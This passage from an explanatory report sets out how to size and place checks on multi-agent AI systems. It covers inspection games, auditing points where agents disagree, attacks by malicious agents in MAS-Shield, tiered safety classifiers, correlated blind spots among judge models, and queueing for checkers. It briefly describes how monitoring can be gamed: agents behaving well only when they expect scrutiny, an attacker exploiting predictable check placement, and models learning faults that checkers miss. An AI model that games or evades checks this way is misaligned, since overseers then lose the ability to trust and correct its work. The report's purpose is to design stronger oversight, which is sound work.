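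The citizen gains *g* from a crime and incurs a penalty *P* if the inspector inspects. If the inspector inspects with probability *y*, a crime is worth *g* − *yP* on average, so the citizen is indifferent between offending and not offending when *y* = *g*/*P*. The inspector loses *k* on each inspection and receives a reward *r* for detecting a crime, so the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the citizen offends with probability *k*/*r*. At these two rates, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

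If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 50, the inspector looks 20% of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 10%, but the crime rate stays the same because it depends only on the inspector's cost and reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports the same "paradox of penalties" in a model where an AI solver produces work and an AI auditor decides whether to audit it. A larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing but leaves the probability of aligned behaviour unchanged.

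The paradox depends on an inspector who checks less when cheating becomes less attractive. A designer can prevent that by setting a fixed coverage, or share of work checked, in the controlling software. A worker that weighed its gains and penalties would then behave well whenever coverage × catch rate × penalty exceeded the gain from cheating. If that gain is a fifth of the penalty and the catch rate is 80%, coverage above 25% is enough.

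Much of this may not carry over to AI agents. Many of their faults are mistakes, and a penalty can't deter a worker from a mistake it doesn't know it is making. It is also unclear what the penalty would be. An agent pays no fine when a checker rejects its work, and a new instance often starts with no memory of earlier rejections. Developers can use the verdicts in training, which gives later versions a reason to avoid rejection, but this training may teach a model to produce faults the checker doesn't notice. Even for people, the equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise their choices.

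Agents may still adapt to a checking schedule, which is a second reason to keep some checks random. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by suspicious behaviour, so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny. But unless a designer has measured a lower fault rate under checking, it is safer to set the budget based only on the faults that checks catch, without counting on deterrence.

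### Checking where workers disagree

When several workers attempt the same task, their disagreements are an obvious sign of risk. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a checker that examines only the points where the workers' lines of reasoning diverge.

The system splits each worker's reasoning into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree, which branches wherever the workers' reasoning diverges. At each branching point, the checker receives the steps the workers share and the next few steps along each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. It follows that branch to the next disagreement.

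This saves a lot of reading. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read all the reasoning and 2,046 for a model that solved the problem again. It also raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points over a majority vote, averaged over four kinds of team and four benchmarks. On school mathematics problems where most workers were wrong but at least one was right, AgentAuditor picked the right answer 65.35% of the time, compared with 6.70% for the ordinary judge. Part of that difference may come from Yang and colleagues training their checker not to favour a branch merely because many workers supported it.

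The method helps little when all the workers make the same mistake, because there is then no branching point and the wrong answer goes through unchecked. How much this matters depends on how often workers fail together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) explores this with an exact model of nine workers voting on a yes-or-no question.

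In the main version of the model, each worker is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases. In the other 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a misleading document that all the workers read, raises each worker's error rate to 80%. The team can accept the majority's answer or replace it with a checker's, which is wrong 2% of the time in both kinds of case. Without checks, the final answer is wrong in 11.57% of cases.

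Krishnamaneni compared three ways of using the same number of checks. The first checks close votes (5–4 or 6–3), the second checks cases at random, and the third uses the true probabilities in the model to rank cases by how much a check should reduce the error. Krishnamaneni then repeated the calculation with a more severe shared failure, in which each worker is wrong 90% of the time.

| Worker error in a shared failure | Cases checked | No checks | Close votes | Random | Ranked |
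|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

The last four columns give the share of wrong final answers. With the milder shared failure, checking close votes is the best use of the budget. With the severe one, it does worse than checking at random. The reason becomes clear when Krishnamaneni's formulas are used to work out how often the majority is wrong for each split of the votes:

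| Vote | Majority wrong, 80% worker error | Majority wrong, 90% worker error |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When shared failures are severe, they often make all nine workers wrong together, so almost a quarter of unanimous answers are wrong. A 6–3 vote is then fairly good evidence that no shared failure has occurred. The ranked rule therefore uses nearly all its checks on unanimous and 5–4 votes rather than on those in between.

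The model assumes that the checker stays reliable when the workers fail together, which in practice means it needs its own evidence. If the checker is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case gives 11.80% wrong answers in the milder version, slightly worse than not checking at all. The comparison also favors the ranked rule unfairly, because the rule uses probabilities that no real team knows. Krishnamaneni suggests estimating them by collecting cases with trusted answers across the whole range of votes. Until a team has done that, it should send at least some unanimous answers to the checker.

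Teams also need to keep the information such a rule depends on. If nine workers report to three leads, and each lead passes on only its group's majority answer, the orchestrator can't tell a 9–0 vote from a 6–3 one. It can even get the majority wrong. If the groups cast two, two and zero votes for "yes", two leads report "yes" although only four of the nine workers voted for it. Passing on the vote counts avoids both problems and makes the messages only slightly longer.

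These results come from synthetic votes, so the percentages are not estimates for real agents. But the reversal follows from arithmetic and would occur in any team whose shared failures are severe enough. Most teams that divide work among agents also make only one attempt at each task, so they have no votes to examine.

### Checking where a fault would spread

When one worker's output becomes another's input, an output's place in the workflow also helps indicate its risk. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined which steps most deserved a check in workflows where a planner divides a task into linked steps.

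They had good reason to be selective, because adding one verifier to one step raised cost by up to 53.2 times and latency by up to 28.9 times. These are the worst cases. The workers used a model with 8 billion parameters, while some verifiers used one with 70 billion or debated over several rounds, and many verifiers also revised the output instead of only returning a verdict. Even so, the numerical example's assumption that a check costs the same as the work looks fairly moderate by comparison. Higher spending didn't reliably improve results, and verification sometimes lowered accuracy.

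Ro and colleagues looked for the vulnerable steps in workflows by damaging one step at a time. They ran each workflow normally, then changed a step's instructions, removed some of its context, or replaced its output. They reran everything after that step and measured how much worse the final result got. The experiment covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs.

Faults in the last step did the most damage, since no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most, because a misunderstanding there can affect everything that follows. Faults in the middle steps did less, except in steps that combined many inputs. The number of later steps that used an output made little difference to the damage.

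Sherlock therefore checks the last step first, then the opening step, then the middle steps in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks. The complete system, which also chooses a suitable verifier for each step, improved accuracy by 18.3% on average over the same workflows without verification. This figure doesn't isolate the benefit of placement, and the unverified workflows used less computing.

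The break-even rule depends on both the probability of a fault and the loss it causes, but the fault experiment estimates only the loss. A middle step that fails half the time may need a check more than a final step that almost never fails, so a designer should combine Sherlock's order with a record of where faults occur.

Sherlock also reduces the time spent waiting for checks. It starts later steps before the verifier has finished, and discards their work if the verifier changes the output substantially. This shortened the average time to a fully verified result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark, but discarded work wastes some computing. The approach suits work that can be discarded, but not steps that send an email or move money.

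*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a defence against malicious agents, chooses which agents to check rather than which steps. It treats the team as a network and scores each agent by adding three measures: how many others it communicates with directly, how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, and how short its own routes to the rest are. The system then checks the top-scoring 30%. If an agent's output passes, the system skips the agents that fed into it; if not, it works backwards to find where the problem started.

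In the main experiments, one of six workers deliberately misled the others. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark of common-sense questions for three of the five network shapes, and the average over all five.

| Network | Attack, no checks | Random agents checked | Central agents checked | All agents checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent at the centre | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
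| Chain | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Complete, with every agent linked to every other | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Average of all five | 67.2% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

Checking the central agents worked almost as well as checking everyone, but checking randomly selected agents already recovered most of the lost accuracy. Choosing central agents instead added only 2.3 points on average. It added almost nothing in the complete network, as expected, since all the agents there are equally central. The experiment is also small, because 30% of six workers is about two agents.

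Skipping checks on the agents behind an approved output saves money but makes each mistake by a checker more harmful. If a checker wrongly passes a central agent's output, the system also treats the work behind it as sound. With a fixed ranking by position, an attacker could also take over an agent at the edge of the network and expect less scrutiny. A few random checks would reduce that risk too.

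### Screening cheaply before checking carefully

Position and disagreement are indirect signs of a fault. Another option is to have a checker that uses little compute look at every output and pass the doubtful ones to a checker that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this tiered design to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a lightweight layer quickly rejected most candidates and left the ambiguous ones for more intensive processing.

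The average cost per output is

cost of the screen + (share passed on × cost of the careful check).

A fault is caught only if both the screen and the careful checker catch it, so the combined catch rate is the screen's catch rate multiplied by the careful checker's catch rate on the outputs it receives. Suppose the team in the example adds a screen that costs $0.10 per output and sends the careful checker 95% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, and that the careful checker's rates stay the same as before.

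| Per hour | Careful check of everything | Screen, then careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Careful checks | 200 | 47.5 |
| Checking cost | $240 | $77 |
| Faults caught | 8 | 7.6 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 9.5 | 1.9 |

The tiered design costs about a third as much as carefully checking everything and catches almost as many faults. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, the team would gain from going back to checking everything carefully only if a fault cost more than about $400. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the sound outputs that a screen flags are also likely to confuse the careful checker.

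The screen can raise many false alarms without much harm, since a flag leads only to another check. Misses are more serious. If the screen flagged only 60% of faulty outputs, the team would catch just 4.8 faults an hour, even with the careful checker catching its usual 80% of the faults it sees. A designer should therefore set the screen to flag anything doubtful, and should occasionally send the careful checker some outputs that the screen has cleared.

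Anthropic has published unusually detailed costs for such a system. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models that monitor conversations with Claude and block attempts to get dangerous information, such as information about chemical weapons. They check conversations with users rather than the work of other agents, but the economics are similar. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version added 23% to computing costs. A newer classifier that read each answer together with the question was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the earlier version.

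Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier, which cost about a third as much, in front of the careful one. It read all the traffic and passed on roughly 10%. The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier. Replacing the careful classifier with an updated one cut the cost by a factor of 3 on its own, so the tiers and the other changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

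The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it still read everything, so making the careful check more efficient would have saved little. The next improvement was to screen with a linear probe, a simple formula that checks the calculations the model already performs while writing for signs of harmful content. This needs almost no extra computation. In earlier tests by Anthropic, such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. With a probe as the screen, and a probe combined with a classifier for the careful check, the system used less than one-fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a final overhead of about 1%.

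Few teams can expect savings on that scale. A probe needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. Dangerous chemistry may also be easier to recognise with a quick check than a subtle programming error. For coding agents, a small model combined with a test suite might be a more realistic screen.

The two tiers can also use different voting rules. In MAS-Shield, three small models screen each selected output, and if any of them flags it, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote. When no agent was malicious, the screen alone wrongly flagged 10.9% to 12.7% of cases, and adding the panel reduced this to between 1.9% and 3.1%. The full system added 13.9% to running time, while a defence that used majority voting throughout added 48.0%.

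False alarms from the screen matter more when the careful check has a fixed capacity. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models regulators who use AI to find violations that people must then review. It concludes that partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, and that when review capacity is short, the false alarm rate matters as much as the amount of detection. In the example, a screen that flagged 40% of sound outputs instead of 20% would raise careful checks from 47.5 to 85.5 an hour without catching any more faults.

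## Choosing how many checkers should examine the same output

A team can send each output it decides to check to a single checker or to a panel of several. A panel uses more compute, and how much it improves the checking depends on how the system combines the checkers' verdicts and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The simplest rules count how many checkers flag an output. An any-flag rule rejects the output if at least one checker flags it, a majority rule if more than half do, and a unanimity rule only if all do.

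The table applies each rule to three checkers, each with the 80% catch rate and 5% false alarm rate from the numerical example. It assumes that the checkers err independently and that the system calls them one at a time, stopping once further verdicts can't change the result.

| Rule | Faults missed | Sound outputs flagged | Checking cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% | $240 |
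| Any flag | 0.8% | 14.3% | $665 |
| Majority | 10.4% | 0.7% | $506 |
| Unanimity | 48.8% | 0.01% | $269 |

The any-flag panel misses a fault only if all three checkers miss it, which happens with probability 0.2³. But any of the three can also raise a false alarm, so the panel wrongly flags 1 − 0.95³ of the sound outputs. A unanimity rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets a fault through if even one checker misses it. Majority voting misses fewer faults and raises fewer false alarms than a single checker, although it misses far more faults than the any-flag rule.

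The costs differ because the rules need different numbers of checks. With unanimity, a second checker examines only the 17.5 outputs an hour that the first one flagged. With majority voting, every output needs two checks, but only about 21 of the 200 need a third to break a tie. The any-flag rule saves few checks, because most outputs are sound and have to pass all three checkers.

An any-flag rule suits actions such as deleting a database, where a miss does much more harm than a delay. Unanimity makes sense when a wrong rejection does more harm than a miss, for example if a flag shuts down a running service. For ordinary work, majority voting mainly reduces false alarms. In the example, it catches only one more fault an hour than a single checker, but it flags 1.4 sound outputs instead of 9.5. If redoing an output costs $1.20, that improvement isn't worth an extra $266 an hour.

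### How shared blind spots limit a panel

It is optimistic to assume that checkers miss faults independently, especially when they are copies of one model. Suppose instead that every checker misses the same 10% of faults, and that each still misses 20% overall. Each then misses one in nine of the remaining faults. The table compares the two cases under an any-flag rule.

| Checkers | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, 10% shared blind spots | Sound outputs flagged |
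|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |

In general, if *m* is the miss rate of one checker and *s* is the share of faults that all of them miss, *n* checkers miss

s + (1 − s) × [(m − s) / (1 − s)]^n.

The second term shrinks quickly as *n* grows, but *s* stays the same. No number of copies can get the miss rate below 10%.

The first checker in the example costs $30 per fault it catches. If errors are independent, a second costs $137 per additional fault caught and a third costs $645. With the shared blind spots, those costs rise to about $246 for the second and about $2,100 for the third. These figures leave out the cost of the extra false alarms.

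The false alarm column is still calculated as if the checkers' errors were independent. Copies of a model probably share some false alarms, so a real any-flag panel would raise fewer than the table shows. A majority vote would then remove fewer false alarms, because the copies that shared one would outvote any checker that disagreed.

### How similar the errors of different models are

A designer might try to avoid shared blind spots by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used two sets of published answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models on the website Hugging Face and the other from 71 models in HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. For each pair, they counted how often the two models' answers matched on the questions both got wrong. Looking only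 at errors matters because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

In the HELM data, two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. In the Hugging Face data, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Errors were more alike when models came from the same developer, used the same architecture or were of similar size. Pairs of accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for those similarities. Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The cause makes little difference for a panel, because the checkers miss the same fault either way.

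Checkers can share blind spots with workers as well as with each other. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it scored less accurate models too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It scored more accurate models too low because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A checker that made the first mistake would miss faults, and one that made the second would raise false alarms.

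A newer test used more recent models on a task closer to checking. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They converted the average correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This describes how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate a majority vote will be. The table shows results for 400 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge responses.

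| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At this level of correlation (ρ), adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the equivalent number of independent votes above 1/ρ, or about 1.8. The three models' majority vote was barely more accurate than their average member, and on a second dataset, about safety, it was less accurate (68% compared with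 71%).

By the same measure, the 10% blind spot in the arithmetic above corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between two checkers' misses. That is within the range Hossain and colleagues found for leading models, so the example doesn't seem too pessimistic. The comparison is rough because choosing between two responses is a different task from finding faults in one.

An extra judge whose errors are independent of the others' is useful only if it is also reasonably accurate, since a judge that flipped a coin would be independent too. Leading models and small open ones had an error correlation of only 0.07, and the panel that mixed them had the highest effective number of independent judges. That panel still did worse on RewardBench than the three leading models alone, although it did better on the safety dataset.

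Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that five judges gave 90% of that. The experiment resembles Krishnamaneni's nine-vote model but uses real AI models.

### Giving each checker a different job

Another way to reduce shared errors is to give checkers different instructions. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) created 20 different verifiers. Each used either GPT-4o-mini or Gemini-1.5-Flash to check a particular aspect of the answer, such as its logic, facts or units of measurement, by a particular method, such as going through the answer step by step, rephrasing it or testing extreme cases. A worker model produced 16 answers to each question, every verifier approved or rejected each one, and the system selected the answer with the most approvals.

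Lifshitz and colleagues found that adding verifiers usually raised accuracy, by up to 10% for large worker models and up to 20% for small ones. The gains tended to flatten at higher numbers, but the number at which they flattened depended on the task and the worker model, and accuracy sometimes fell before it rose. The researchers therefore found no standard panel size. Choosing the verifiers well seemed to matter more than using many. A subset selected for each subject using separate practice questions beat the full set of 20 in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other.

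They also compared a varied panel with the same number of calls to its best member. The varied panel won seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. On 300 general knowledge questions, its average advantage was only 1.2 percentage points. On 100 graduate-level science questions, it ranged from 8 points better to 6 points worse, depending on the worker model. Giving copies of a model different instructions can also make them more useful. When GPT-4o-mini verified its own answers in several roles, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 69% to 76%.

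These results are about picking the best of 16 answers, which is easier than deciding whether a single output is acceptable. If every verifier is too lenient, the best answer can still get the most approvals, but a lenient checker judging a single output lets faults through. The models also date from 2024. Even for picking the best answer, a panel was a poor use of a small budget because its calls left too little money for generating answers. Singhi and colleagues found much the same for repeated checks.

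Later work supports combining different verifiers more than repeating one. *Weaver*, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines several weak verifiers and improved performance by up to 8.5% over the best of them alone. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark in which models check advanced mathematical proofs step by step. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score from 61.5 to 74.6 on a measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, but sampling several judgements in parallel brought no substantial gain. A designer whose budget covers two checks may therefore do better to run a single check that is twice as long.

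Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two different agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. Their agents were small open models that answered questions instead of checking answers, and the result doesn't hold for every kind of difference. Two agents that differed only in their assigned personas scored 87.3% when voting on school mathematics, while 16 with the same persona scored 89.7%.

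### Whether checkers should discuss their verdicts

Panel members can vote separately or discuss the output first. Discussion might let one checker point out a fault that the others missed, but it can also spread one checker's mistake to the whole panel. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by having a team's members investigate the team's own failures.

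Their method begins with a list of every component that could have caused the failure. Each agent then reviews its own part in the work and writes a report on itself and the others. The agents read all the reports, question each other, and vote privately on which component was at fault. The voters are workers rather than dedicated checkers, but the voting problem is the same.

In one test, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used a simulated trading firm with 12 agents, one of which had a planted fault, such as inventing a corporate scandal. They had the agents vote at different points in the process to see what each stage contributed, and compared the results with a single call in which the same model read the whole record. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each arrangement identified the faulty agent, and its token use relative to the single call.

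| Arrangement | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 54% | 33% | 40% | 1 |
| Vote after reading the log | 83% | 67% | 37% | 7–11 |
| Vote after writing own report | 85% | 83% | 67% | 14–23 |
| Vote after reading all reports | 36% | 34% | 54% | 19–25 |
| Vote after questioning each other | 67% | 48% | 50% | 78–111 |

The agents did best when they wrote their own reports and voted without reading anyone else's. Reading the other reports reduced accuracy sharply because many of them mentioned a harmless oddity in one analyst's data feed, which contained financial results from after the simulated date. Agents that had correctly identified the culprit still voted for it but also added the analyst, so the analyst received at least as many votes as the real culprit.

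Questioning reversed some of the drop in scores for two of the three models, but it was by far the most expensive stage, bringing the full procedure to roughly 80 to 110 times the cost of a single call. Across all three benchmarks and three models, it raised scores by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, after reading the reports had lowered them by 12.9.

The comparison with the single call is less certain than the comparison between stages. The single call had a much smaller budget, and nobody tested how it would do with more. The voting system also flagged exactly as many components as were at fault, a number a real team wouldn't know, while the single call's answer was scored as given. Every case contained a known failure, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms on sound work.

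Checkers on a panel should all give their verdicts before any of them sees another's. This takes no extra work and preserves whatever independence they have. Discussion may work better where a proof or test can settle the argument, which was not possible here.

### Why the 3f + 1 rule does not set the size of a panel

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to be sure of reaching agreement when up to *f* of them can behave arbitrarily, including by lying. A group with one faulty member therefore needs at least four members in total. This well-known formula applies to reaching agreement within a group, not to choosing how many checkers should examine the same output.

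An example with three agents shows why so many are needed. Suppose agent A tells B to release an output and tells C to hold it. When C tells B that A said "hold", B can't tell whether A sent conflicting messages or C is lying. With a fourth agent, D, each honest agent can compare three accounts of A's message and take the majority.

The proof assumes that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that agents can detect a missing message. It also assumes that agents can misreport what others told them. If messages carry unforgeable signatures, agents can detect these lies and the 3f + 1 requirement no longer applies.

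Most checking systems don't have this problem, because the checkers report directly to one controlling program that counts their verdicts. If that program is reliable and at most *f* checkers are wrong about an output, a majority vote needs only 2*f* + 1 checkers to get it right. To ensure that at least one checker catches a fault, *f* + 1 are enough, though a single mistaken checker can then block sound work. If one checker may be wrong, a majority vote therefore needs three checkers, and catching a fault needs two. The 3*f* + 1 rule matters when there is no trusted controller, for example when agents belonging to several companies must agree on a shared record.

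The larger difficulty is setting *f*, the limit on how many members can fail at once. The theorem doesn't require independent errors, since it allows faulty members to fail in the same way or even to conspire. But engineers usually justify the limit by using separate machines that are unlikely to break together. Four copies of one model on four machines can survive the loss of a machine, but a shared blind spot makes all four wrong about the same output. A system built to tolerate one fault then has four, and the copies agree on the wrong verdict.

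### When something else is worth more than another copy

The value of an extra checker depends on how many of the faults missed by the existing checkers it catches. In the example with shared blind spots, one checker misses 2 faults an hour. A second copy, with the same 80% catch rate, finds on average 0.9 of those 2. A different checker that catches only half of all faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's, finds 1. So a checker with a lower catch rate can be the better addition, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

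Adding another copy of a checker is worth considering when it misses faults mostly by chance. For example, a checker that overlooks a mistake in a long document may notice it on a second reading. Designers can test this by rerunning the checker on faults it missed. If it catches many of them, copies will help, although a longer check might help as much. If it misses them again, the team needs a different approach.

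What to add depends on why the current checkers miss an error. If one model has trouble with a particular kind of reasoning, a different model may not. But the results for GPT, Claude and Grok show that using a model from another company isn't enough, so a team should choose the second model by testing both on the same faulty outputs.

If a program can observe an effect of the fault, a tool-based test is usually the better choice. Meiklejohn likewise ranks running code above rereading it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a checker for agents that operate a computer. After the worker finishes, the checker inspects the resulting files and web pages without changing them, so the system can repeat the check without restoring the computer to its earlier state.

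If the worker relied on bad information, as in Krishnamaneni's shared failures, the checker needs new evidence, whatever model it uses. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the checker runs its own web searches to test whether a proposed answer meets the question's conditions. It has the same design and search tools as the worker and differs only in its instructions, so it adds a new search aimed at the answer.

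None of these studies directly compares a tool or a new source with an extra copy on the same faults, so the reason to prefer a tool or a new source is partly arithmetic. In the example, about 1.1 faults an hour remain after two copies have checked the output, and 1 of those is in a blind spot that the copies share. A third copy would catch 0.1 faults an hour. A test that caught only half of the blind-spot faults would catch 0.5, five times as many, and might cost much less to run than another call to a model.

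## Calculating the number of checkers as the workforce grows

Once a designer has decided how much work to check and how many checkers should examine each output, the number of checkers depends on how fast work arrives and how long a check takes. For most checking, that number grows roughly in proportion to the workforce, but for some kinds of oversight it grows much faster, and for others it hardly grows at all.

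### The checking load

The checking load, *R*, is the average number of checkers that the arriving work keeps busy:

R = N × λ × p × k × t

Here *N* is the number of workers, λ is the number of outputs each worker finishes per hour, *p* is coverage, *k* is the number of checkers that examine each checked output, and *t* is the length of one check in hours. (In the earlier cost formula for repeated attempts, λ meant the relative length of a check.)

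In the numerical example, 100 workers finish 200 outputs an hour. With 30% coverage and one checker per output, 60 outputs an hour need a check, and each check takes 10 minutes. This creates 10 hours of checking work every hour, so *R* = 10.

Because the factors multiply, halving the length of a check saves as many checkers as halving coverage. The values are averages, so *k* does not have to be a whole number. In the example, a majority panel of three that stops after two matching verdicts averages about 2.1 checks per output. The length of a check should include everything that occupies the checker, such as loading the project and waiting for tests to finish.

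The fault rate is not in the formula, but it affects the load indirectly, because riskier work should get more coverage and rejected work comes back to be checked again. With full coverage, the load in the example is about 33. It would rise to about 36.5 if workers redid the flagged outputs on top of their usual two an hour and the system checked the redone outputs too.

### The checkers' share of a fixed number of agents

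Some systems can run only a limited number of agents at once. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor ran each team on a single large machine, and several hundred agents typically filled it. In a system like that, every extra checker takes the place of a worker.

Let *x* = λ*pkt*, which is the checking load per worker. A team of *N* workers then needs *xN* checkers, or *N*(1 + *x*) agents in total. The checkers' share of the team is

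x / (1 + x).

The table applies this to the example and shows how many outputs a team of 100 agents, including its checkers, would produce.

| Coverage and checkers per output | Load per worker, x | Checkers' share | Outputs per hour from 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 30%, one checker | 0.10 | 9.1% | 182 |
| 100%, one checker | 0.33 | 25% | 150 |
| 100%, majority panel that stops early | 0.70 | 41% | 118 |
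| 100%, three checkers | 1.00 | 50% | 100 |

With three checkers per output, only half the agents are checkers, because three 10-minute checks take as long as the 30 minutes needed to produce the output. If each check also took 30 minutes, three-quarters of the agents would be checkers.

At these shares, every checker would be busy all the time. A real team needs some spare checking capacity, or outputs will wait a long time to be checked.

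### Why queues lengthen as checkers approach full use

Several outputs may arrive together, followed by none for a while. A checker can't use the quiet period to get ahead, because the next outputs don't exist yet, so when the next burst arrives, some outputs have to wait. If outputs arrived at regular intervals and every check took the same time, a checker could work without a break and nothing would wait.

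The less idle time a checker has, the longer it takes to clear a burst. For a single checker with randomly timed arrivals, the average wait before a check begins is

t × u/(1 − u) × (1 + v²)/2,

where *u* is the share of time the checker is busy and *v* measures how much checks vary in length (their standard deviation divided by their average). If *v* is 1, which is a common assumption, the waits for a 10-minute check are:

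| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |
| 99% | 16.5 hours |

At 100% utilization, the formula gives no finite answer because the queue never settles at a stable length. A team with a checking load of 10 therefore needs more than 10 checkers.

Waits also grow when checks vary in length. Suppose a checker is busy 80% of the time. If every check takes exactly 10 minutes, the average wait is 20 minutes. If nine checks in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average check still takes 10 minutes, but the average wait is 65 minutes. Sending the long checks to a separate group would keep them from delaying the short ones.

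Average working time can therefore be a poor guide to delay. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a human team that handles tasks either manually or with AI help. It finds that AI can reduce the average time people spend on each task while increasing the average wait across the workflow.

If workers stop until a checker approves their output, the queue can't grow without limit, because a waiting worker produces nothing new. In the example, a worker would spend 30 minutes on an output and at least 10 minutes waiting for its check, so it would finish at most 1.5 outputs an hour instead of 2. At full coverage, the load from 100 workers would fall from 33 to 25 or less, but the workers would be idle at least a quarter of the time.

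### The square-root staffing rule

Managers of telephone call centres have long faced the same problem, and they often follow the rule of providing *R* + √*R* staff, where *R* is the load. The square root is there because work arrives at random. If a checker were always free, the number busy would average *R*, with a standard deviation of √*R*. The rule therefore provides enough checkers for demand one standard deviation above average.

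The next table applies the rule to the example at 30% coverage, rounding up. The waiting figures come from the Erlang C formula, the standard calculation for a pool of servers that share one queue. It assumes random arrivals and the same variation in check lengths as the table above (*v* = 1).

| Workers | Load, R | Checkers | Share of time busy | Outputs that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
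| 10 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 3.3 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 71% | 17% | 26 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100 | 110 | 91% | 24% | 14 seconds |

The smallest team needs twice as many checkers as its load, while the largest needs only 10% more. In a large team, a burst from some workers is likely to coincide with a lull from others, and any free checker can take the next output. Outputs would wait an average of about 100 minutes for a single checker that was busy 91% of the time, but they wait an average of only 14 seconds for a pool of 110 equally busy checkers.

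This saving depends on sharing the pool. Dividing 1,000 workers into ten teams of 100, each with its own 14 checkers, raises the total from 110 checkers to 140. Dividing them into a hundred teams of ten raises it to 200. Separate pools may make sense if the teams do such different work that their checkers can't replace one another.

√*R* is a reasonable default, but the right amount of slack depends on what delay costs. *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* gives a more general rule,

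R + y × √R,

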